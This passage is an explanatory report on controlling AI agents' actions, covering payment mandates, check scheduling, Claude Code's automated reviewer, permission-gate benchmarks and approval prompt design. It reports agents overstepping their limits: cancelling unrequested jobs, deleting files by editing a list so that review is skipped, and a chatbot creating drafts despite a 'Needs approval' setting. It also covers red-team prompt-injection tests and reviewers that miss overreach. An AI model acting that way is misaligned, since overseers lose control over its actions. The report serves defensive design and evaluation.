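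The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open specification for these mandates. In April 2026, Google released version 0.2, which added support for payments made while the user is away, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. AP2 isn't a finished standard yet. According to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, a working group will evaluate and develop it together with a contribution from Mastercard.

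AP2 uses a checkout mandate for the goods and a payment mandate for the money. The kettle purchase would work like this:

1. The shopping agent drafts both mandates with the customer's conditions, such as one kettle of this model from this shop for at most $60.
2. A screen controlled by ordinary software shows the conditions to the customer, who approves them with, say, a fingerprint. The software signs the mandates, which are now "open" because they aren't yet tied to a particular purchase.
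3. When the kettle is back in stock, the agent fills a basket and the shop signs a record of its contents and price.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates tied to that basket and presents them with the open ones.
5. The shop checks the goods against the customer's conditions, and the payment companies check the money.

If the customer is present, they can approve the final basket, so no open mandate is needed. Whether or not the customer is present, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the checks to run in deterministic code.

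AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists conditions including a maximum per payment, a total budget, permitted payees, payment dates and how often the agent may pay. The protocol recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task. In a sample from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, an agent may buy one pair of trainers from one shop for up to $200, and the mandate expires after an hour. A mandate to buy a kettle that might be out of stock for a week would need a longer expiry.

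AP2's designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. A manipulated agent might still make a bad purchase, but the mandate limits how much it can spend and where.

An agent that could use a $60 mandate five times could spend $300, the same problem as the five $90 refunds. Under AP2, a shopping agent should therefore not present a mandate again unless it receives a receipt showing that the earlier attempt was rejected. For repeated payments, the budget condition adds each new payment to a running total. Payment companies may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to, so this protection partly depends on the software that controls the agent's signing key.

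A user who approves a budget has not approved every choice an agent makes to meet it, and may dislike some of them. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000. The Legal Context Protocol records the terms an agent accepts and pauses higher-risk choices until a person approves them. A non-refundable hotel would be an obvious reason to pause.

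The mandate can also require that a purchase be reversible. AP2's *A2A Extension* shows an earlier version of AP2 with a setting that required purchases to be refundable. Version 0.2 doesn't list that condition, although developers can define new ones. Version 0.2 also lets a shop bring the customer back to confirm a purchase, for example when the request doesn't identify a specific product.

EMVCo, the technical body behind the EMV card specifications, has put a related draft framework out for consultation. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would give the companies involved in a card payment access to information about what the consumer authorised.

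### When to check during a long task

In a long task, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a ten-step task correctly only about 60% of the time, since $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$.

Zhou and colleagues built a model that calculates when an agent should pause for a check. They first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks each. Participants usually looked at the final result first. If it was wrong, they went through the steps from the start to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the work from there. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

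The model estimates how long this process will take for each possible schedule of checks. Suppose the user last verified step $i$ and the agent will pause after step $j$. If each kind of work takes the same time at every step, the expected time to finish the task is

$$T(i,j) = t_{\text{confirm}} + P\,V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} Q_m\big[(m-i)\,t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{correct}} + (j-m+1)\,t_{\text{redo}} + V(m-1)\big]$$

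$P$ is the chance that every step since $i$ is correct, and $Q_m$ is the chance that the first mistake is at step $m$. $V(k)$ is the shortest expected time to finish once the user has verified step $k$. The part in brackets adds the time to find the mistake, explain the correction, redo the affected steps and finish the task. The software works backwards from the final step and chooses the checks that minimize the total expected time.

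If an agent makes a mistake at step 2 of 10 and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps. With a check after step 5, it has to redo only four. But if the first five steps are correct, the extra check only takes up time.

The best schedule for checks depends heavily on the agent's reliability. In a simulated 16-step task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when the agent was right 70% of the time or less. At 99%, it had only one, at the end. When four steps in the middle were less reliable than the rest, more of the checks were placed there. When each check took longer, the checks were further apart.

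Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community. Each participant supervised a simulated agent in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game, once with intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end. Intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred intermediate checks, and seven preferred checking only at the end.

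Most of the saving came from tasks with early mistakes, where intermediate checks cut the time by about 29%. When the mistake came in the middle, the checks saved about 2%, and when it came late, they added 4.5% to the time. The comparison probably overstates the average benefit, because the researchers put a mistake in every task they compared. At the accuracy rates they used to plan the checks, about a third of tasks would have contained no mistakes. Those rates were only 87.5% to 93% per step, and a more reliable agent would need fewer checks under their model.

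Zhou and colleagues' model assumes that results are clearly right or wrong, that users don't know the task well and so review it from the start, and that mistakes carry over into later steps. It also assumes that once a user verifies a step, all the earlier steps are correct. But in the first study, participants failed to identify an existing mistake in 5 of 40 trials. The refund formula accounts for such misses with its catch rate, while this model has no equivalent term.

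A more serious limitation for a company is that the model minimises the user's time without counting harm. It assumes the agent can fix any mistake by redoing the step. At 99% accuracy per step, about 15% of 16-step tasks would still contain a mistake, yet the model's solution is only a final check. That is reasonable for editing a photo, but if the fourth step pays a supplier, the check comes after the money has gone. Zhou and colleagues suggest future work on mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

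Suppose the retailer recalls a faulty kettle and asks the staff version of its assistant to refund 400 customers $48 each. The assistant spends five steps working out who should be paid, then starts issuing refunds. Each refund is below $100, but together they come to $19,200. If each step is 95% reliable, the list has a 23% chance of being wrong. Suppose a wrong list would typically waste 10% of the money, or $1,920. A 40-minute check that costs $20 and catches 75% of wrong lists would prevent an expected loss of more than $300. The check should happen after the list is complete and before the first refund.

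## Choosing whether a person, a standing rule or a second model decides

A threshold determines which actions need a decision, but the retailer still has to choose who or what makes that decision. A staff member can judge each action as it comes up. A standing rule can allow, forbid or require approval for a whole kind of action. A second model can review each action.

A person, a standing rule and a second model differ in cost and in the information they can use. When a customer asks a retailer to refund a cracked kettle, a member of staff can ask for a photo and notice something odd that nobody anticipated, at $1.50 a review. A rule costs almost nothing but covers only the cases its author foresaw. A second model might cost 2 cents a refund and can consider the customer's story, but its answers may vary.

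Most products combine human decisions, standing rules and a second model. Rules that forbid an action should run first, and no later approval should override them. Otherwise, the reviewer could approve a payment to a new bank account despite the retailer's rule against such payments. If two rules disagree, the stricter one should apply, as it does in Yan's proxy. If an "ask" rule took precedence over a rule forbidding an action, the decision would pass to a person, who might well allow the action.

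### How auto mode works in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users before it ran commands or changed files. In auto mode, an automated reviewer makes most of those decisions. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several paid plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

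Suppose a programmer asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work in a shared code store. The agent reads the project's notes, edits a list of branches in the project folder and then tries to delete several branches from the shared server. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the checks that each action goes through:

1. The software applies the standing rules. A rule that forbids the action blocks it, a rule that says "ask" brings up an approval prompt, and a narrow rule that allows it lets it run.
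2. Built-in tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, run without review. The agent can read the notes.
3. Edits inside the project folder also run without review, because programmers can inspect and reverse them with version control, software that records every change. The agent can edit the list.
4. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including typed commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and tasks handed to other agents. The reviewer gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. The deletion reaches this step.
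5. If the quick answer is to block, the model goes over the same material again and reasons before it decides.
6. An approved action runs. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way, and repeated blocks bring in the user.

Anthropic gives a similar deletion as an example of what the reviewer should block. The request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

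Adding the slower check to the quick one blocked fewer harmless actions but let more overreach through. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the slower one cut that to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases of overreach, the share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate for the two checks together could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

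Auto mode also suspends some of the user's own rules. For example, programmers often create a rule that allows every command beginning with "python", which in effect allows any program. If that rule stayed active, the most dangerous commands would pass at step 1 and never reach the reviewer. Anthropic admits that its list of rules to suspend can't be complete.

### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which could persuade the reviewer to approve a bad action, and the tool results, where injected text usually arrives. When Anthropic put both back, the reviewer did worse on Anthropic's collection of overreach cases. When Anthropic also removed the user's messages, the reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

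If the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, a reviewer that doesn't see tool results can't tell whether the agent found it in a search or made it up. Anthropic has since given the reviewer a few selected facts, such as whether a code store is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. A separate check scans tool results for injected instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads them.

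With this material, the reviewer checks the action against more than twenty kinds of forbidden behaviour, including destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code and interfering with other people's work. It then considers a short list of exceptions and whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user agrees to it. By default, the reviewer trusts only the code repository the agent is working in, but a company can list other systems it owns for the reviewer to trust.

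The retailer can't copy this design unchanged. Claude Code treats the user's messages as evidence of what the agent may do, which is reasonable when the user owns the work. But a customer who writes "please refund me $90" would benefit from the refund and has no authority to approve it. Michael and Roesner raise the same problem with customer-service agents, which serve people with conflicting aims and can't let any one of them set the permissions. The retailer's reviewer should judge each refund by the returns policy and the order record, and treat the customer's message as a claim to check. Because that message may be an attempt to mislead the reviewer, the retailer still needs the limits in code.

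### Actions that the reviewer can't approve

Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve some actions, even when the user asks for them. The main example is sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To do that, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Companies can add actions to this list, which Anthropic calls "hard denies".

The name is slightly too strong, because a model still has to recognise that a command belongs to the category, and a disguised command might get past it. For actions that must never run, Anthropic tells companies to put a rule in their centrally managed settings. Ordinary software then blocks the action before the reviewer sees it, and nobody can override the block from inside a session. The reviewer's milder block rules are easier to get around, because an exception added by one developer can cancel a company's block. Anthropic's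 *Configure auto mode* confirms that rules requiring a person's approval also apply before the reviewer sees an action.

### Anthropic's comparison with human approval

Anthropic published its evidence for the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users had been approving 97% of the prompts that asked about single actions. That figure alone doesn't prove they were careless, since most of the commands were probably harmless. But users rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent presented. People evidently do push back on an agent in some situations, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they think it's dangerous.

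To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

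The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the reviewer would have allowed. If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 943, barely more than the reviewer alone. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed level. This decline is consistent with repeated prompts wearing people down, though testers who answered 50 prompts may have differed from the others in how quickly they clicked.

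The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss, but the setting probably widened it. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and a programmer might look harder at a command that could delete a year of their own work. Each tester saw only one planted command, so we can't tell from the study whether people become more careful after they catch one. The commands were also blatant, which favors a model that works from a written list of dangers. Anthropic was testing its own product, which it had a commercial reason to promote.

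Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Actions the user hadn't explicitly requested caused harm of 7 or above in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

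This comparison is weaker than the experiment because nobody assigned the sessions to a mode at random. Programmers might keep manual approval on when they work with live databases, where serious damage is possible. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm overall.

Two outside companies, each commissioned by Anthropic or working in partnership with it, tested auto mode against attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming work. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the reviewer, and Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The share of attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%.

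Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode's reviewer works, because Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of attempts without a reviewer. The same test gives better evidence about OpenAI's automated reviewer. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with the reviewer on.

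In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that automated review is better than constant prompts but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Willison also doubts that any reviewer could stop an attack in which a project's instructions tell the agent to install an ordinary-looking package that steals data. Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

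### Requests that leave the limits unsaid

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on harder cases, where the user's request is honest but vague. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete branches or stored files. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". The agent may cancel only that user's jobs for that ticket and must leave similar jobs in the system alone.

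Ji and colleagues tested auto mode as it stood in April 2026, before Anthropic made it the default, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. The agent attempted 142 actions that went beyond the request, and 115 of them (81.0%) ran. That rate is far above the 17% that Anthropic measured, mainly because the test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Even so, Anthropic lists cancelling a job that the agent only guessed at among the actions the reviewer blocks, and 17 of the 32 wrongful job cancellations in this test got through.

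Some of the misses came from the system's design. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the file that listed them, which had the same effect. That file was inside the project folder, so these edits skipped review at step 3. They accounted for 51 of the 115 misses. The reviewer saw 91 actions that it should have blocked and let 64 of them through (70.3%). It also blocked 22 of the 69 that were fine (31.9%).

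The retailer would make the same mistake if it required a review before its assistant used the refund tool but let the assistant freely edit a spreadsheet of refunds that the finance team pays every Friday. The review would protect very little, because the assistant could add refunds to the spreadsheet without one.

Newer versions had similar trouble. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, reports results on the benchmark for three products, including Claude Code 2.1.311, released after Anthropic's August changes. Each product's reviewer judged the actions of that product's own agent.

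| Product | Actions beyond the request that the reviewer approved | Permitted actions that it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.311 | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex 0.164.0 | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code 0.26.1 | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three tools, Codex, Qwen Code and Claude Code, blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones. A stronger reviewing model didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. With Claude Code, it reduced the number of forbidden actions let through from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and the software counts a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

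Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. For instance, one user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key allowed the agent to delete only files belonging to that user, which the reviewer had no way to know.

When the researchers added a sentence stating whose files the agent could delete and where, the reviewers did much better on the same actions. Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, Codex's from 92% to between 20% and 26%, and Qwen Code's from 80% to 20%. Wrongful blocks fell to 3% or less. The agents also stopped proposing forbidden actions when they repeated the tasks with the added sentence, with none in 384 runs.

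This changes how to read the 81%, because much of what looked like poor judgement by the reviewer was a missing rule. No decider can apply a limit that nobody has stated, though a careful one might ask. The improvement is probably a best case, because the researchers took the added sentences from the answer key, and real rules will have gaps.

Even after the researchers had stated the rules, reviewers that couldn't read the results of earlier tool calls missed 60% of wrongful job cancellations in a version of the test that used the same checking procedure for every model. A cancellation command contains only a job number, and the owner's name appeared in those results. Adding the results cut the miss rate to 4%. Anthropic leaves them out to keep injected text away from the reviewer, so it may be better for ordinary software to look up the owner and give the reviewer only that fact.

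Codex's reviewer rated how well the user had authorised each action and how risky it was. In one run, it still approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually on the grounds that they were reversible or small. If a limit is meant to be firm, code should block any action the reviewer rates "not authorised".

### When users write the rules

If unstated limits cause so many errors, the obvious remedy is to have users state them. Yan tested this with 113 people from the United States without a software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions, buying a $25 airport lounge pass or announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

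Participants in one group approved or refused every action. In another, a model let some actions run and passed the rest to the participant. Those in the last group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and opening private information.

| Who decided | Participants | Average prompts | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when the assistant asked |
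|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model, with doubtful actions passed to the participant | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The participant's standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

After adjustment for differences between the actions, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the design with a model, although that difference was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups completed nearly all the required actions and felt similarly in control.

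The rules were weak because most of them just had the assistant ask the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Broad categories explain part of this. A "never" rule on spending would have blocked the ride to the airport that the user needed, so "ask" was a sensible choice. But every action that opened private information was overreach, so a "never" rule there would have blocked nothing the user needed. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for private information. The others may have kept the choice open because they couldn't know what would come up that day.

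It is less clear why people with standing rules approved more overreach when asked. They may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the real dangers, but Yan's experiment can't test that. Some approvals may also have been reasonable. Yan counted an action as overreach if the day's tasks didn't require it, so the $12 travel insurance counted even if someone was glad to have it. The money and messages were imaginary, which probably made people more relaxed about both.

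Chance differences between the groups are a smaller worry. Yan recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after the random assignment, but the original random sample gave a similar result.

People asked to write broad rules for an unfamiliar agent mostly put the decision off. This doesn't show that standing rules fail, since an "allow" or "never" rule takes effect every time. Yan suggests that software could look for patterns in a person's choices and propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient while still asking about new ones. The retailer's team has an easier task because it knows the company's products and can write the rules for all customers at once.

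### Why the two experiments are compatible

Anthropic found that an automated reviewer stopped far more dangerous actions than people did. But in Yan's experiment, the design that included a model blocked slightly less overreach than people who decided everything themselves. What happened after the model detected a problem explains the apparent contradiction.

Yan's model could allow an action or pass it to the participant, but not block it. It caught all 7 overreach actions and passed them to participants, who approved them 46.1% of the time. The 53.9% in the table therefore measures people's decisions, while Anthropic's 89% measures a reviewer that blocks actions itself.

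If Yan's model had blocked every action it flagged, no overreaching action would have run. But it also flagged three required actions, including the ride to the airport, so the assistant would have failed at 3 of its 11 tasks. A reviewer that blocks actions gives more protection, but more of its mistakes harm the user.

People also refused much more in Yan's experiment. When they decided on every action, they refused about 60% of overreach, compared with 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of everyday actions, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single dangerous command among many routine ones. The type of material and the frequency of problems could each have a large effect on refusal rates, and neither experiment separates the two.

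Both experiments suggest that adding a person at the end is a poor way to fix a weak control. When a model or rule flags with high confidence that an action breaks a stated limit, it should usually block the action. Passing the action to a person makes more sense when that person has information the system lacks.

### Reviewers that users can't see

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposals and identified three aims: deterministic enforcement, sparing users the work of writing detailed rules, and expressing rules in a precise formal language. Twelve proposals tried to reduce users' work, and eleven used a formal language. Five combined deterministic enforcement with little work for the user, but none achieved all three aims. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

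The researchers also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Most relied on frequent approval prompts. Where they didn't, users typically got an automated reviewer they could barely inspect or control. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote computer, offered no permission settings for that browser.

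Their sharpest criticism concerns the Claude chatbot, which offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". The chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though email drafts were set to "Needs approval". According to the browser's log, the software had marked the call as needing no approval, and Claude said it had inferred permission from the request. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. Users could prevent it only by cutting off the tool.

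The decision was probably harmless, because creating a draft is a low-risk action and the retailer's table rates it that way. But the setting was misleading, because an administrator who chose "Needs approval" to meet a company rule would have believed that a person was checking each action when a model was deciding some of them.

Codex handled this better, with a visible setting for automated review that was off by default. But the setting covered every tool in the session, so a user couldn't have a model review file changes while approving emails themselves. These details may already be out of date, because vendors change these products often, and in October Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default in most of its Claude apps. The retailer can avoid the problem by showing in its settings who or what decides, and by logging whether a rule, a model or a named employee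 allowed each action.

### Matching the decider to the action

The evidence favours using each decider where it has the information to be right.

| Kind of action | Decider | Retailer's example |
|---|---|---|
| Code can check every condition, and the answer doesn't depend on the story | Standing rule | Allow lookups of the customer's own orders and forbid payments to new bank accounts |
| The action is frequent, the possible loss is small, and the answer depends on what someone wrote | Automated reviewer, inside limits set by rules | Refunds up to $100 |
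| The action is rare and costly, or the decision needs facts or authority that the system lacks | Person | Refunds above $100, and closing an account for suspected fraud |

Email changes can stay under a rule that allows them with an undo period, because a reviewer would be no better than a rule at telling the owner from a thief.

An automated reviewer could help the retailer most with small refunds. The 170 daily refunds below $100 lose the company $136 a day, but having staff check them all wouldn't be worth the cost. Suppose a reviewer sends 40% of the wrong refunds and 5% of the proper ones to staff, who would then check about ten a day. If staff catch 75% of the wrong refunds they see, they prevent about $41 of losses a day. The reviewer, the staff time and the occasional wrong refusal together cost about $20 a day, so the retailer saves roughly $20 a day overall.

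The 40% is deliberately modest. Anthropic's 89% was measured on blatantly dangerous commands, and a false story about a cracked kettle is much harder to spot. The result depends heavily on false alarms. If the reviewer sent 15% of proper refunds to staff instead of 5%, the checks would cost about $50 a day and the retailer would lose money on them. The retailer should measure both rates on its own past refunds before it lets a reviewer decide anything.

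Staff would still decide on about 30 large refunds a day, few enough to review each one properly if the approval prompt includes the evidence they need.

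## Designing approval prompts that people can judge

The customer with the cracked kettle also reported that a $240 blender arrived broken, so refunding the blender requires an employee's approval. Suppose the employee sees this prompt: "The assistant wants to issue a refund to resolve the customer's complaint. Allow or deny?"

To judge this request, an employee needs to know what the customer asked for, what the returns policy allows, exactly which payment will go out, what it will lead to, and whether anyone can undo it. The prompt includes none of this, so even a careful employee has to either look everything up or trust the assistant.

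Plain wording helps but isn't enough. The prompts in Yan's experiment used everyday language, and people still approved much of the overreach. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 30 approved a phone call to the airport that nobody had requested, while only 7 approved a public post about the user's trip. Participants were probably judging whether each action seemed harmful, more than whether the task called for it. Showing the original request next to the proposed action might help, although Yan didn't test that.

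### When the last step looks harmless

Sometimes a proposed action looks fine even on a careful reading. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, the agent asks to send report.csv to an approved auditor. The user wanted the auditor to receive only totals, but the file contains raw invoice rows, and the request doesn't show this. A reviewer who sees only this last step has no reason to refuse.

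A full log of the agent's actions contains the evidence, but it is spread across separate entries. One records that the agent selected raw rows, and a later one records that it wrote report.csv. The reviewer must connect both to the attachment and then compare the result with the user's restriction.

Hossain and colleagues designed a prompt that makes these connections for the reviewer. It quotes the user's restriction word for word and identifies the tool, file and recipient from recorded events instead of the agent's account. A line just above the buttons shows that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that sending it would transfer it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind that statement. The prompt doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the consequence with the restriction.

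The same thing can happen with the blender. Suppose an employee agreed yesterday to send the customer a replacement. Either the replacement or a refund is reasonable alone, but together they give the customer a new blender and $240. A check of past payments wouldn't reveal the replacement, because the retailer hasn't paid anything yet.

### Comparing four prompts

Hossain and colleagues tested their design on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions about email, cloud documents and purchasing. Each person used one of four prompts and judged 12 proposed actions, half of which broke the user's restrictions.

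| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool call and its arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact call, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
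| The same facts, with related events linked and the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points when people saw the plain log instead of the short description, and by another 8.3 points when the researchers linked the same facts together. The second drop is uncertain, since after adjustment it was 7.9 points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. People decided about five seconds faster with the linked version than with the log.

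Linking events also requires reliable records from every tool the agent uses. A team without these records could start by showing the exact call, the original restriction and a short log, which accounted for most of the measured benefit. The linked version is worth adding if the records already exist.

The linked version did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of several intermediate steps. People approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too compressed for these cases and that a small diagram or step-by-step explanation might work better.

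The researchers also assumed that the stated consequences were correct. In a real product they would come from a monitor, which sometimes misses violations. A confident but wrong statement could mislead a reviewer who would otherwise have checked, and the researchers haven't yet tested whether people notice such errors. The prompt should therefore show when evidence is missing.

The fall in legitimate approvals matters more than it appears to in the table, because most real requests are legitimate. Suppose the retailer's staff behaved like the people in the study and 20 of every 1,000 large refunds were wrong. Replacing the short description with linked evidence would stop about six more wrong refunds, saving about $1,110 at an average of $180 each. It would also make staff refuse about 57 more proper refunds, at a cost of $10 each, and add almost five hours of reading at $30 an hour. The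 retailer would gain about $400 overall, but it would lose money if the refunds averaged less than about $115.

These figures are only a rough guide, because the participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, and someone who knows that bad requests are common will probably refuse more requests, good and bad. The retailer's staff would see a wrong refund about once every two days, so they might refuse fewer proper refunds but miss more wrong ones.

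### What reviewers actually read

Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests from agents. Of the 107 who answered this part of the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. Some look only at particular details, with 31.8% checking the file named in the request and 25.2% focusing on the command or title. In the invoice example, the file name and the command are the parts that look harmless.

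People pay more attention when they can see a reason to. In the survey, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Most (81.3%) said they were more likely to approve access with clear limits, and 67.3% said they were less likely to approve a request that didn't match what they had asked for. These answers are self-reported, so people are probably less careful than they say.

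Salerno and colleagues also recommend that prompts show whether an action can be undone and how. "Delete 40 files" is a different decision if the next line reads "You can restore them from last night's backup." An irreversible action could carry a stronger warning.

Older research on web browsers suggests putting such facts in the main text. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. They found that warnings can work, but that their effect varies widely. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, but past 70.2% of Chrome's warnings that a connection might not be secure. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of the connection warnings, so few people are likely to see a decisive fact placed behind a link.

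Extra clicks didn't seem to help much either. Firefox users had to click three times to get past a connection warning, and 84% of those who made the first two clicks also made the third. Adding an "Are you sure?" step to the blender refund would probably annoy staff more than it would make them think.

### Why repeated approval is not a preference

An employee who approves 40 blender refunds in a row may be tired or in a hurry, so the approvals don't necessarily mean they want the software to allow blender refunds automatically. In Salerno and colleagues' study, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee stopped caring because the requests all looked similar, and another often approved them without much thought when rushing to finish something. Anthropic also found that testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

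Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval alone as evidence of what someone will want in future. That is a problem for systems that learn permissions from past choices. Michael and Roesner found two proposed systems that update their rules this way without letting users prevent or reverse the update. Commercial products can also make a single decision last longer than the user expects. When Michael and Roesner tested Claude Cowork in mid-2026, they found no way within the app to withdraw its access to a folder. New sessions started without access, but reopening an old session restored it.

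The retailer's software can still use the 40 approvals to suggest a rule. It should send the suggestion to the manager responsible for refunds, state exactly what the rule would allow, and show how many of the 40 turned out to be wrong. The rule should have an end date, and the manager should be able to cancel it at any time.

### Approving a plan instead of every step

Fewer, larger decisions may get more attention. Claude Code users rejected whole plans far more often than single actions, as Anthropic found.

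The kettle recall is a good case for approving a plan, because nobody will read 400 separate refund prompts carefully. A single prompt can show the number of customers, the rule used to select them and the total cost. It can also list unusual cases, such as customers who have already returned their kettle.

The reviewer should be able to correct the plan as well as accept or reject it. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people using an AI agent as a daily assistant, participants could add, delete, edit or split steps before the agent began. At the retailer, an employee who spots six customers wrongly included on the list could remove them and approve the remaining 394 refunds.

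Approving a plan has two main weaknesses. A well-written plan can still be wrong, as *Plan-Then-Execute* warns. An agent may also depart from a good plan, and *From Plan to Action* (2026) found that agents varied notably in how closely they followed a standard one. The retailer's code should therefore issue a refund only if the customer and amount are on the approved list. The system should ask for approval again before paying a customer who isn't on the list.

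Reviewers can't approve some steps in advance because the content doesn't exist yet. If the plan ends with "email the customers", the reviewer can approve sending an email but not its wording. The assistant should show the reviewer the finished message before it sends 394 copies.

### Tying approval to the exact action

An approval is worth little if the agent can change the action afterwards. The assistant might describe a $240 refund but submit a call for $420, through a mistake or because of injected text. In the survey, 62.6% of practitioners doubted whether agents were really doing what they claimed. The retailer can prevent this kind of mismatch in four steps:

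1. The application saves the proposed call, including the tool, the order number, the amount and the card that will receive the money.
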